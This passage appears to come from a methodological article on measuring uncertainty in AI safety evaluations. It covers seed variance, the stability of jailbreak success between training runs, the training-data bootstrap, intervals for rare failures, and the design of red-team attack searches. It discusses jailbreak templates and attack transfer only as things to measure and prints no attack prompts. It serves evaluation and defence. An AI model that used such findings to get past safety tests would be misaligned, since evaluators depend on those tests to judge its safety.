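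These changes are hard to see in an average over thousands of prompts. If the interaction is independent across prompts, it adds only about 0.3 points to the standard error of one model's average over 3,212 prompts. With 100 prompts, it would add about 1.5 points.

The changes matter more to a developer with a fixed list of requests that every version of a model must refuse. When a prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model, it did so on another model from the same pretraining run in 75.0% of cases. This fell to 60.9% for a different run on the same data and 58.7% for a run on different data. Only about 0.2% of prompts went from at least 90% on one pretraining run to at most 10% on another. But across twelve models trained on the main dataset, only 4.7% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on all twelve and 6.7% succeeded at most 10% of the time on all twelve, while the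 other 88.6% did neither.

Rankings of attacks are also unstable. The same template, out of 91, was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

The interaction does not seem specific to one safety dataset. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for three base models with examples from other public sources, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original examples.

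### The same seed does not repeat the run

To test whether a developer could remove seed variance by fixing the seed, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The initial weights matched the original's exactly, and the data came in the same order. The final models still differed almost as much as models trained from different seeds.

| Pairs of models on the main dataset | Correlation |
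|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seeds | 0.985 |
| Separate pretraining runs from the same seed | 0.844 |
| Separate pretraining runs from different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between different runs and the same run. The researchers also trained one model that shared only an earlier run's initial weights and another that shared only its data order. In that comparison, the correlation was 0.822 when runs shared either one and 0.823 when they shared neither.

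The remaining randomness comes from the hardware. Graphics processors split a calculation into parts and can add up the results in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a short test with three runs from the same seed, more than 90 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed after the first step. These differences grew over a full run. By the end, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's weights and those of a model trained with a different seed.

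For a confidence interval, separating seed randomness from hardware randomness makes little difference, because the unit to resample is the training run, and runs with different seeds already include both. The distinction matters more when comparing two recipes. Giving both the same pretraining seed is unlikely to make their errors cancel, since even two runs of one recipe with the same seed are barely more alike than two runs with different seeds. A useful paired comparison starts both recipes from the same checkpoint, such as one base model that receives both versions of the safety training.

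The safety stage was much more repeatable. The researchers retrained twelve models from the same base models with the same safety-training seeds, changing only how the work was divided among processors. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999, and the average non-refusal rate moved by at most 0.96 points. By comparison, changing the safety-training seed gave a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The safety stage probably repeats so well because it is far shorter than pretraining and starts from a finished model, so rounding differences have less chance to grow.

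### Over-refusal is less stable than harmful compliance

An evaluator can't assume that two safety scores have the same seed variance, even for the same models. The twelve models on the main dataset complied with between 46% and 51% of jailbreak attempts. Their over-refusal rate on benign prompts, many of which resemble harmful requests, ranged from 26% to 43%. Across all 25 recipes, Chang and colleagues put the standard error of a single model at 4.51 points on benign prompts and 3.44 on jailbreak prompts.

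*Safety for Whom?* found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with only two seeds. The model was trained to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. The paper compared the two seeds after each of twelve passes through the data, for three mixtures of training data. The table shows the largest difference between seeds on each measure.

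| Measure | Prompts | Largest difference | Upper limit on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 250 | 8.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Over-refusal on benign political prompts | 1,539 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Refusal of harmful political prompts | 6,000 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Refusal of harmful prompts paired with the benign ones | 1,539 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe responses, average of three benchmarks | 2,915 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

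The last column gives the largest standard deviation that decoding noise and interaction could produce in the difference between two seeds, if both sources of variation were independent across prompts. Each difference reported is the largest of about 36, so a value around twice this limit would not be surprising. The 8.0 points on XSTest could therefore be mostly noise from a small test. The 6.5 points on benign political prompts and the 4.1 points on harmful ones are too large to be explained this way, so changing the seed must have shifted many answers in the same direction.

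Two seeds show that such shifts happen but give only a rough idea of their size. They are enough to judge a very large effect. When the study added benign training examples close to the refusal boundary, over-refusal on the benign political prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, a much larger change than any difference between seeds.

Scores vary less across reruns of some recipes. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the models from the five reruns of the refusal-suppression recipe refused between 13% and 16% of harmful prompts. Interaction and decoding noise on 100 prompts could produce that spread without any seed effect.

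### Runs that occasionally go wrong

A standard deviation summarizes runs well when they scatter evenly around their average. That may not be true of the three runs, each with a different seed, that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used to train a Greek reasoning model. Two runs scored about 76, and the third scored 68.7. The third run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. They think an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three is a more likely description of these results than even scatter.

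If they are right, the recipe's average is about 74, but no run scores close to that. An interval around 74 could be correct for the average and still mislead a developer who is about to train one model. That developer would want to know how often runs fail and how badly.

Three training runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well. If one of the three fails, the exact 95% binomial interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Even with five runs, a developer would have a 13% chance of seeing no failures if the true rate were one in three. Scores would then appear to vary little between seeds, and both the bootstrap and the *t* interval would be far too narrow.

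The Greek experiment did not test safety, and its model has a different architecture from the models in the safety studies, so safety training may not fail in the same way. Despite the failure, all three Greek runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which was the main purpose of the training. A recipe can therefore be very stable on one measure and unstable on another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more training datasets to improve the accuracy score before they tested the effect of the seed. The 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than every difference between datasets and training methods that they had been trying to explain.

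### From small open models to frontier models

Studies have shown that seed variance can be too large to ignore in open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. There is much less evidence on pretraining than on fine-tuning. The safety studies that repeated only the fine-tuning used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, while Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining only for models of up to 1 billion. They knew of no earlier study comparing which jailbreaks work across separate pretraining runs with the same data and safety training.

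The main obstacle to repeating the full training is computing time. Pretraining one of the study's 1-billion-parameter models took about 745 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with about 30 hours for the safety training. In earlier work cited by the study, each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on the older A100. Repeating only the safety training takes far less time, but it misses the variance from pretraining. In the study's data, the pretraining run contributed about 60% of the chance variance in a model's average score on jailbreak prompts, and nearly all of the interaction.

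The correlation between pretraining runs on the same data showed no clear trend with model size. It was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and other results are mixed. Jordan's image classifiers differed less in quality after longer training, but the larger of the two BERT models was less stable than the smaller one. Which training stage matters more can also change. Chang and colleagues note that in earlier work on BERT, a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' predictions more than a new pretraining seed did, the opposite of what they found for jailbreaks.

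Chang and colleagues trained their models on example responses and then on preferences between pairs of responses, but left out the reinforcement learning stages of the procedure they were following. The seed comparisons in the other studies above don't cover reinforcement learning either, so none of these studies estimates how much it adds to the variance of a safety score.

Frontier models usually comply with few harmful requests, so the same underlying variation would look smaller in their scores than in those of a model with a rate near 50%. An error of 3.44 points at a rate of 53% is equivalent on the log-odds scale to about 0.7 points at 5% and 0.14 points at 1%. These figures are only illustrative, since there is no evidence that the log-odds variation is the same in larger models. Even so, a seed effect of a few tenths of a point could matter when a developer reports harmful response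 rates of around 1%.

Outside researchers can test part of this on closed models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, which lets users set a seed. Each run on Alpaca cost $17.42. Fine-tuning made this model less harmful, unlike the open models, and the paper suggests that OpenAI applied additional safety measures during or after the training. Researchers can measure the spread in scores across runs, but they can't tell how much of it comes from the seed alone. Only the developer can repeat a closed model's pretraining or original safety training.

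## Resampling the training data with the seed held fixed

Rerunning a recipe with new seeds shows how much a safety score varies when the training examples stay the same. Anyone who plans to use the method on other data also needs to know how much the score depends on the particular examples in the training set. Ferrer and colleagues point out that some methods may be more sensitive than others to outliers and mislabelled examples, so a comparison between two methods could give a different result on a new training set. The training-data bootstrap estimates this dependence by resampling the examples and retraining. The simplest version uses the same seed for every run.

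```
seed = 17

repeat M times:
    data  = n examples drawn from the n training examples, with replacement
    model = train(data, same settings, seed)
    save the model's score on the test prompts

data variance = variance of the saved scores
```

The test prompts stay the same throughout.

The procedure is meant to isolate the effect of the data by starting every run from the same initial weights and shuffling its examples in the same way, but it may not do so for neural networks. They have many good solutions, and small differences during training can decide which one a run reaches. If an algorithm always found a single best solution, the result would depend only on the data, as *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* notes.

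### Five tasks with 200 runs per source

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks: classifying small photographs, labelling the pixels of an image, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 models with different values of that source and everything else fixed at its initial setting.

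Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, added about as much variance on average as changing the initial weights.

Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the contributions do not add up to the total variance, which is one limit on what we can conclude about training data from these figures. A likely reason is the data-by-seed interaction, the part of a score specific to a particular combination of dataset and seed. For example, a seed that gives an unusually safe model on one resample may give an unusually unsafe one on another. As with the prompt and seed bootstraps, both experiments include the interaction, so adding their results counts it twice.

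The test examples also changed along with the training examples. For the photographs, the team pooled all 60,000 images and drew a new training, validation and test set for each run, with no image in more than one set. This out-of-bootstrap scheme makes good use of a small dataset, but its "data" variance includes the variance from which test examples were drawn.

The limited size of the test set seems to explain most of the variance from data sampling. Bouthillier and colleagues drew this conclusion because the observed standard deviations on the three classification tasks roughly matched the textbook formula for a single rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 250 test examples and an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. An evaluator could have estimated this part of the variance from a single trained model with a prompt bootstrap.

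*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates test-set noise from real differences between the trained models by also scoring each model on a held-out set much larger than the test set. Safety evaluators can usually avoid mixing the two because their test prompts come from a different source than the training examples, so they can resample the training data and keep the test set fixed.

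In the two language tasks, the figure for initial weights reflects only the effect of varying the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT model, so the experiments don't measure how much another pretraining run would have changed the scores.

### An ensemble on every resample

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) kept the test examples fixed and trained several models on each resample. They wanted to explain why deep ensembles (groups of models trained on the same data with different seeds) give useful estimates of how uncertain a prediction is.

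The models' disagreement on each test example was measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is zero when a prediction gives one answer a probability of 100%, and highest when all answers are equally likely. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a skin lesion is malignant and another gives 10%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while their average, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50%, the disagreement would be zero.

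Jain and Bates then split the disagreement in two:

total disagreement = resampling term + seed term

The seed term is the disagreement among models trained on the same resample, averaged over resamples. The resampling term is the disagreement between the average predictions of the ensembles. Three of the four tasks used ten models on each of ten resamples, plus ten on the original data, for a total of 110 models per task. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images, it was feasible to train only four models on each of four resamples, plus four on the original data.

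| Task | Training examples | Resampling term ÷ seed term | After a rough correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The seed term was about two to five times as large as the resampling term. The true gap is probably wider, because an average over ten models still contains about a tenth of the variation between seeds, which inflates the resampling term. With equal numbers of resamples and seeds, this adds roughly 1/10 to the ratio of the resampling term to the seed term, or 1/4 for ImageNet. The last column subtracts this amount, treating disagreement as if it behaved like a variance.

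Jain and Bates also checked whether the seed matters as much on the original data as on resampled data. Disagreement among models trained on the original data was 83% to 94% as large as the seed term, so resampling changed the effect of the seed only slightly.

### Why the two studies rank the sources differently

The two studies measured different things, so their different findings on whether data or seeds matter more do not necessarily conflict. Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the test set along with the training set, which added test-set variance to the share they attributed to data. Jain and Bates excluded test-set variance by comparing predictions on the same test examples.

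The studies also measure variation differently. Jain and Bates measured disagreement on individual examples, much of which can cancel out in an average score. Jordan's image classifiers, for example, made different mistakes after retraining but had almost the same accuracy on the full distribution. A large seed term for individual examples therefore doesn't imply that a refusal rate will vary much between seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues changed the initial weights and the data order in separate experiments, while Jain and Bates changed all the training randomness at once.

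The interaction between seed and data also falls under a different source of variance in each study. Jain and Bates compared seeds within each resample, so their seed term includes the interaction as well as the seed effect. Bouthillier and colleagues varied the data at fixed seeds, so their data variance includes the interaction as well as the data effect.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show how much this choice can matter. They analysed a simplified neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. When the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, its variance can grow without limit. One standard way of splitting the variance attributes this growth to optimisation, and another attributes it to data sampling. Adlam and Pennington give the interaction between the two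 its own term and find that the growth comes from that term.

### What one fixed seed leaves in the variance

The same three-way split shows what the fixed-seed bootstrap measures. For a model trained on one dataset with one seed,

score = mean + data effect + seed effect + interaction

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses an ensemble of infinitely many models with different seeds to define the variance due to sampling. Similarly, the data effect here is the average score over all seeds for one training dataset, minus the overall mean. Let *D*, *T* and *J* be the variances of the data effect, the seed effect and their interaction.

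With one fixed seed, the seed effect is the same in every run and drops out of the variance. The interaction still changes with each resample. Averaged over the seeds the evaluator might have picked, the result is

fixed-seed bootstrap variance = *D* + *J*

so the procedure isolates the data effect only if *J* is small. The result for one particular seed can be higher or lower than this average. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), for example, set the model seed to 0 and retrained on 50 random splits of the data. More splits would not show whether seed 0 was typical.

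The table compares two cases with the same pure data effect. It gives variances in squared percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets. In both cases, the variances for the seed effect and the interaction add up to 9, which matches the 3-point spread between checkpoints in the earlier worked example.

| Design | Large interaction (*D* = 4, *T* = 1, *J* = 8) | Small interaction (*D* = 4, *T* = 8, *J* = 1) |
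|---|---|---|
| Pure data effect | 4 (2.0 points) | 4 (2.0 points) |
| One seed for all resamples | 12 (3.5 points) | 5 (2.2 points) |
| A new seed for each resample | 13 (3.6 points) | 13 (3.6 points) |

If the interaction is large, the fixed-seed bootstrap triples the variance attributed to the data, and fixing the seed barely changes the result.

Theory and experiments suggest the interaction can be large. In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) analysed two-layer networks and found that the interaction between training examples and initial weights often dominates the variance and can exceed the separate effect of either. Training adjusts only the last layer of these networks, as in Adlam and Pennington's work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

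Experiments with fully trained networks show how the interaction could arise. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that an extremely small disturbance early in training reliably sends two otherwise identical runs along different paths. Resampling disturbs training far more, because it removes about a third of the distinct examples. After the paths separate, the shared seed may no longer make the two models alike, and variation that would have been a seed effect becomes interaction. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiments, rounding differences alone made models from the same seed almost as different as models from different seeds.

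Resampling also changes the data order, even with the same seed. The seed determines how positions in the training set are shuffled, but a given position now holds a different example, so the first batch of a run contains different text.

Fixing the seed may work better for fine-tuning, because a safety-training run starts from a finished model, and Kwok and colleagues found that disturbances quickly lose their effect as training progresses. An evaluator can check this by training on a few resamples with the same few seeds. If a seed that scores high on one resample also scores high on the others, much of the seed variance is shared across resamples, and fixing the seed removes it. If the ranking of the seeds changes with every resample, most of the seed variance comes from the interaction between seed and data.

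### Several seeds for each resample

The remedy is to train *K* models on each resample, each with a new seed, and average their scores. Averaging reduces the variance from the seed and from its interaction with the training data to 1/*K* of its single-run size. The variance that remains can be estimated from the differences between scores within each resample, then subtracted.

```
for each resample m from 1 to M:
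    train K models on resample m, each with a new seed
    average[m] = mean of their K scores
    within[m]  = sample variance of their K scores

W = mean of within[m] over all resamples
D = sample variance of average[m] - W/K
```

*W* estimates *T* + *J*, plus any decoding noise and prompt-by-seed interaction in the scores, so the subtraction removes that noise and interaction too. The procedure needs at least two resamples and two seeds per resample. *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) describes the same design, under the name "ANOVA-based Variance Bootstrap", for computer simulations whose inputs come from limited data.

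Suppose an evaluator draws four resamples of a safety-training set, trains three models on each, and measures these harmful compliance rates:

| Resample | Three scores | Average | Variance within the resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18%, 23%, 22% | 21% | 7 |
| 2 | 20%, 14%, 14% | 16% | 12 |
| 3 | 22%, 26%, 18% | 22% | 16 |
| 4 | 17%, 19%, 21% | 19% | 4 |

The four averages have a variance of 7 squared points. The mean variance within resamples is 9.75, and dividing it by 3 gives 3.25. The estimate of *D* is therefore 7 − 3.25 = 3.75, a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the evaluator had trained one model per resample with a new seed each time, the expected variance would have been about 3.75 + 9.75 = 13.5, a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The evaluator would then have attributed almost twice the true spread to the data.

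Twelve models are still too few for a firm conclusion. If the data had no effect, four averages would have a variance of 7 or more about 17% of the time. The estimate can also be negative, as with the other variance components.

The subtraction requires new seeds for every resample. If the evaluator reuses the same *K* seeds, the seed effect shifts every resample's average equally and adds nothing to the variance between them, so subtracting *W*/*K* removes too much. Reusing the seeds produces a crossed table of scores, with resamples in place of prompts, and the analysis of variance used earlier gives *D*, *T* and *J* separately. *J* still includes any decoding noise.

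Keller (2025), in *Experimental uncertainty propagation for neural-network extraction of Compton form factors*, recommends a similar nested design for particle physics, but with data replicas made by adding simulated measurement error instead of resampling. Keller's formula averages the repeated fits but does not subtract the training variance that remains after averaging, so the estimate of the data variance still includes 1/*K* of the training variance.

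Keller also describes a design that needs less compute. It trains one model on each replica and a separate group of models on the original data, then subtracts the variance within that group from the variance across replicas. This assumes that retraining causes the same variation on every dataset, and Keller advises returning to the nested design if the subtraction gives clearly negative results. Jain and Bates's comparison of resampled and original data suggests that the assumption is often reasonable, at least for individual predictions.

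However, the lighter design may need more runs to reach the same precision. If scores are normally distributed, with *D* = 4 and *W* = 9, training one model on each of 30 resamples and 30 models on the original data estimates *D* with a standard error of 4.2. The table shows the nested design with the same total of 60 models.

| Seeds per resample | Resamples | Standard error of the estimate of *D* |
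|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.1 |

Two to five seeds per resample work about equally well. With 600 models, three seeds would still be best, and the standard error would fall to about 0.7. This agrees with *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (Goda, 2016), which describes an unbiased nested estimator whose best number of inner repetitions stays bounded as the budget grows. Extra computing time should therefore go mainly to more resamples.

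The estimate of *D* matters when a claim extends to other training data. All the checkpoints in an ordinary seed experiment share one training set, so training more seeds cannot average out that set's effect on the scores. In the earlier example with five checkpoints and 400 prompts, the variance of the average was 4.40 squared points. Adding *D* = 4 raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.9 points.

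An evaluator who only needs the total variation between training runs, not the contribution of each cause, can follow Ferrer and colleagues' advice and change the seed with every resample. This also gives a better estimate of the average score, because averaging runs that share a seed doesn't reduce the seed's effect. Bouthillier and colleagues measured a similar loss of precision from tuning the hyperparameters only once. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two fully independent runs. When everything except the hyperparameters varied between runs, the average was as precise as an average of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

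### A resample contains fewer distinct examples

The chance that a given example never appears in *n* draws is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is about 37% for a large dataset. Each resample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and the remaining draws are duplicates. Models trained on these resamples can be worse on average than a model trained on the full data.

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, trained image classifiers from the same initial weights on different resamples of the training data. The combined predictions of four such networks were 78.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.7% and 66.5% for four networks trained on all the data from different initial weights. The networks trained on resamples were also individually less accurate than those trained on the full data.

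To test whether duplicate images caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained networks on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the original 50,000. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with resampling, so the main cause was the missing data. Resampling also increased errors in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), where ensembles trained on resamples had errors 3% to 38% larger than ensembles trained on the full data, on all eight regression datasets.

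A safety score could shift in either direction. A model trained on fewer distinct examples of refusals might refuse less often, while fine-tuning on fewer distinct harmless instructions might do less damage to existing refusals. None of these studies measured refusals, so an evaluator should compare the average score of the resampled models with the average for several models trained on the full data. If the averages differ, a percentile interval from the resampled scores will be off-centre. It is better to centre the interval on the full-data average and use the bootstrap only to estimate the variance, though the variance may also differ somewhat for a smaller dataset.

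Jain and Bates instead gave each example a random positive weight from a Dirichlet distribution, which fixes the total of the weights, and multiplied the example's loss by that weight during training. In a large dataset, these weights vary about as much as the number of times an ordinary bootstrap draws each example, so they disturb training by a similar amount. But no example disappears, and only about 10% receive less than a tenth of the average weight. Each example also keeps its position in the dataset, so a fixed seed gives the same data order.

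Jain and Bates hypothesized that this would suit neural networks better. The weights may reduce the shift in the average without removing it. Both methods leave the equivalent of about half the original examples, by a common measure of effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

Duplicates can also inflate the validation score if the training procedure holds back some examples to decide when to stop, because copies of one example can appear in both the training and validation sets. The evaluator can avoid this by separating the validation examples before resampling. As with test prompts, the evaluator should resample related training examples, such as variants written from one template, as a group.

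### The cost in training runs

Each resample requires new training, so the compute needed depends mainly on which stage's data the evaluator resamples. If each run took as much compute as in Chang and colleagues' study, 60 runs would take about 1,800 processor hours for safety training and 44,700 for pretraining. Resampling only the safety data is much more practical, but it doesn't measure the effect of the pretraining data.

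One way to avoid the retraining is to use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if particular training examples had more or less weight. Jain and Bates used them to approximate 100 bootstrap models from a single small network that recognises handwritten digits. The uncertainty estimates were correlated with those from another common method but were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suspect they were smaller because the approximation starts from one trained model and so doesn't capture the randomness of training.

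## Rare failures, attack searches and judge errors

The bootstrap suits scores that behave like averages over many randomly drawn prompts, provided the judge's verdicts are right on average. Safety tests often break one of these conditions, but the software still prints an interval, so the evaluator usually has to spot the problem from the test's design.

### No failures, or only a few

If a model gives no harmful response to any of 200 prompts, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would give no harmful responses on such a test 37% of the time.

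An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes only the failure rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. If the true rate is 1.83%, the chance of no failures in 200 independent prompts is 0.9817²⁰⁰, or 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.83%. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can use a 5% cutoff instead of 2.5%, which lowers the limit to 1.49%. The shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts, gives 1.5%.

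| Failures in 200 prompts | Percentile bootstrap | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.83% | 0% to 1.88% | 0.01% to 1.82% |
| 1 | 0% to 1.5% | 0.01% to 2.75% | 0.09% to 2.78% | 0.12% to 2.74% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 5.0% | 0.8% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% |

The Bayesian column gives the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are one plus the number of failures and one plus the number of other results. This distribution comes from treating every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible before seeing the results.

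Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Like Anglin, they found that the bootstrap and the textbook interval contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so they recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.

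Their simulations drew the true rate evenly from 0 to 1, so few of them resembled a test with very rare failures. With 200 prompts and a true rate just below 0.088%, a single failure puts the Wilson interval's lower limit above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. The exact interval contains it at least 95% of the time when prompts are independent, which makes it the safer choice for a claim that failures are rarer than some threshold.

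When a test has no failures, evaluators can't tell from it how strongly results on related prompts are correlated. If the 200 prompts came from 20 templates with ten prompts each, a cautious evaluator can count templates instead of prompts. No failures on 20 templates gives an upper limit of 16.8% for the share of templates with any failure, and the average failure rate can't exceed that share.

Suppose three retrained models all answer the same 200 prompts without a failure. The safe upper limit on their average failure rate is still 1.83%, based on 200 prompts. Treating the 600 answers as independent trials would give a limit of 0.61%, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, the second and third models add almost no information.

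A limit for the recipe also has to allow for training runs unlike these three. If one run in three produced a model that complied with 10% of harmful prompts and the rest produced models that never complied, the recipe's average would be 3.3%, but a sample of three runs would still contain no bad runs 30% of the time. With no bad runs in three, the exact upper limit on the share of bad runs is 71%. A hierarchical Bayesian model like the one Luettgau and colleagues provide will give a narrower interval, but without any failures its width depends almost entirely on what the user assumed about the seed variance. It is better to report the limit for the tested checkpoints, along with the number of runs.

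### Prompts chosen because they broke a model

Developers often build a test from prompts that have already made one of their models fail. The score on such a test overstates that model's failure rate, and resampling the prompts doesn't reveal the bias, because every resample draws from the same selected prompts.

The variances from the worked example with five checkpoints show the size of the effect. In that example, the average harmful compliance rate is 20%, the prompt effect has variance *B* = 0.09, and the prompt-by-seed interaction has variance *C* = 0.03. Suppose a developer sends a large pool of prompts to one checkpoint, once each, and keeps the 20% that drew a harmful response.

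| Responses to the kept prompts | Expected harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| The responses used to choose them | 100% |
| New responses from the same checkpoint | 80% |
| Responses from a retrained checkpoint | 65% |

The second figure is approximately 0.2 + (*B* + *C*)/0.2, and the third is 0.2 + *B*/0.2. The drop from 100% to 80% comes from decoding noise, since some prompts worked only by luck. The further drop to 65% comes from the interaction, because some prompts work especially well on that checkpoint. A developer who compared the old checkpoint's 100% with a new one's 65% would see an apparent large safety gain from retraining, even though the recipe had not changed.

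The evaluator can remove the first error by choosing prompts using half of a checkpoint's responses and computing its score from the other half. Chang and colleagues did this in their jailbreak study, choosing the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model. On those prompts, another model from the same pretraining run had 99.4% of the non-refusal rate of the model used to choose them, and a model from a different run on the same data had 93.1%. The loss is smaller than in the example probably because these models complied with about half of all jailbreak prompts, so the rate could not fall as far.

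Splitting the responses does not remove the second error. To compare recipes fairly, the evaluator needs prompts chosen without using any of the compared models. Even a clear lead for one attack template may not hold on another model. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another pretraining run 25.3% of the time, and on a model from the same run 2.2% of the time.

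A prompt list can also misrepresent its target even when no prompts were selected based on results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published benchmark. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "attack success rate" on this category is therefore weak evidence about safety.

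### Templates combined with requests

Many jailbreak tests build their prompts by inserting a list of requests into a list of templates. The results for two prompts are then related if the prompts share a request or a template. Grouping the prompts by template accounts for the shared templates but not the shared requests.

The 1,212 prompts of this kind in Chang and colleagues' test combine 91 templates with 300 requests, so each template appears in about 13 prompts and each request in about four. Suppose the average rate is 20%, and templates account for 30% of the variance of a single verdict and requests for 20%.

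| What the bootstrap resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Individual prompts | 1.1 points |
| Requests | 1.5 |
| Templates | 2.5 |
| Templates and requests, after correction | 2.6 |

The last row comes from a two-way bootstrap of templates and requests with Owen's correction, which suits this table because the test includes only about 4% of the possible combinations.

### Attack searches repeated for each model

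In many red-team tests, people or automated attackers search for new prompts to use against each model. This can break the crossed design, in which every checkpoint answers the same prompts.

When every search starts from the same list of harmful requests, the evaluator can keep the crossed table by using requests as rows. Each cell records whether the search succeeded on that request for that checkpoint. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of requests on which the search succeeded, not the share of attempts that worked. The methods for crossed tables apply here, but the interaction and noise terms now include the randomness of the search.

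If attackers also choose what to ask for, each prompt belongs to one checkpoint. Suppose *S* checkpoints each undergo *M* independent searches, each search produces *N* prompts, and each prompt gets *K* responses. Let *G* be the variance between searches on the same checkpoint. The variance of the average score is

*A*/*S* + *G*/(*SM*) + (*B* + *C*)/(*SMN*) + *E*/(*SMNK*)

*B* and *C* appear only as a sum. No other checkpoint answered the same prompt, so the data cannot show whether the prompt would have worked on other checkpoints too.

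The evaluator can still separate differences between checkpoints from everything that varies between searches, provided each checkpoint undergoes at least two searches.

| Checkpoint | Two searches | Average | Variance between searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12%, 18% | 15% | 18 |
| 2 | 20%, 16% | 18% | 8 |
| 3 | 9%, 15% | 12% | 18 |
| 4 | 22%, 26% | 24% | 8 |
| 5 | 14%, 18% | 16% | 8 |

The five averages have a variance of 20 squared points, and the mean variance between searches is 12. The estimate of *A* is therefore 20 − 12/2 = 14, a standard deviation of 3.7 points between checkpoints. The standard error of the overall average, 17%, is √(20/5), or 2.0 points. With a *t* multiplier of 2.78 for five checkpoints, the interval runs from 11.4% to 22.6%. It covers new training runs and new searches together. A bootstrap for this design draws whole checkpoints, with all their searches and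 prompts. The matching mixed model is

```
verdict ~ 1 + (1 | checkpoint) + (1 | checkpoint:search)
            + (1 | checkpoint:search:prompt)
```

With one response per prompt, the last term has to go.

Running every discovered prompt on every checkpoint would fill a crossed table, but it would change what the scores measure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transferred attacks, developed on another model. Each prompt in the table would be a direct attack on the checkpoint where it was found and a transferred attack on the rest. Even if all the checkpoints were equally safe, the direct attacks would score higher because the search developed them on the checkpoint being tested.

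### Success within *k* attempts

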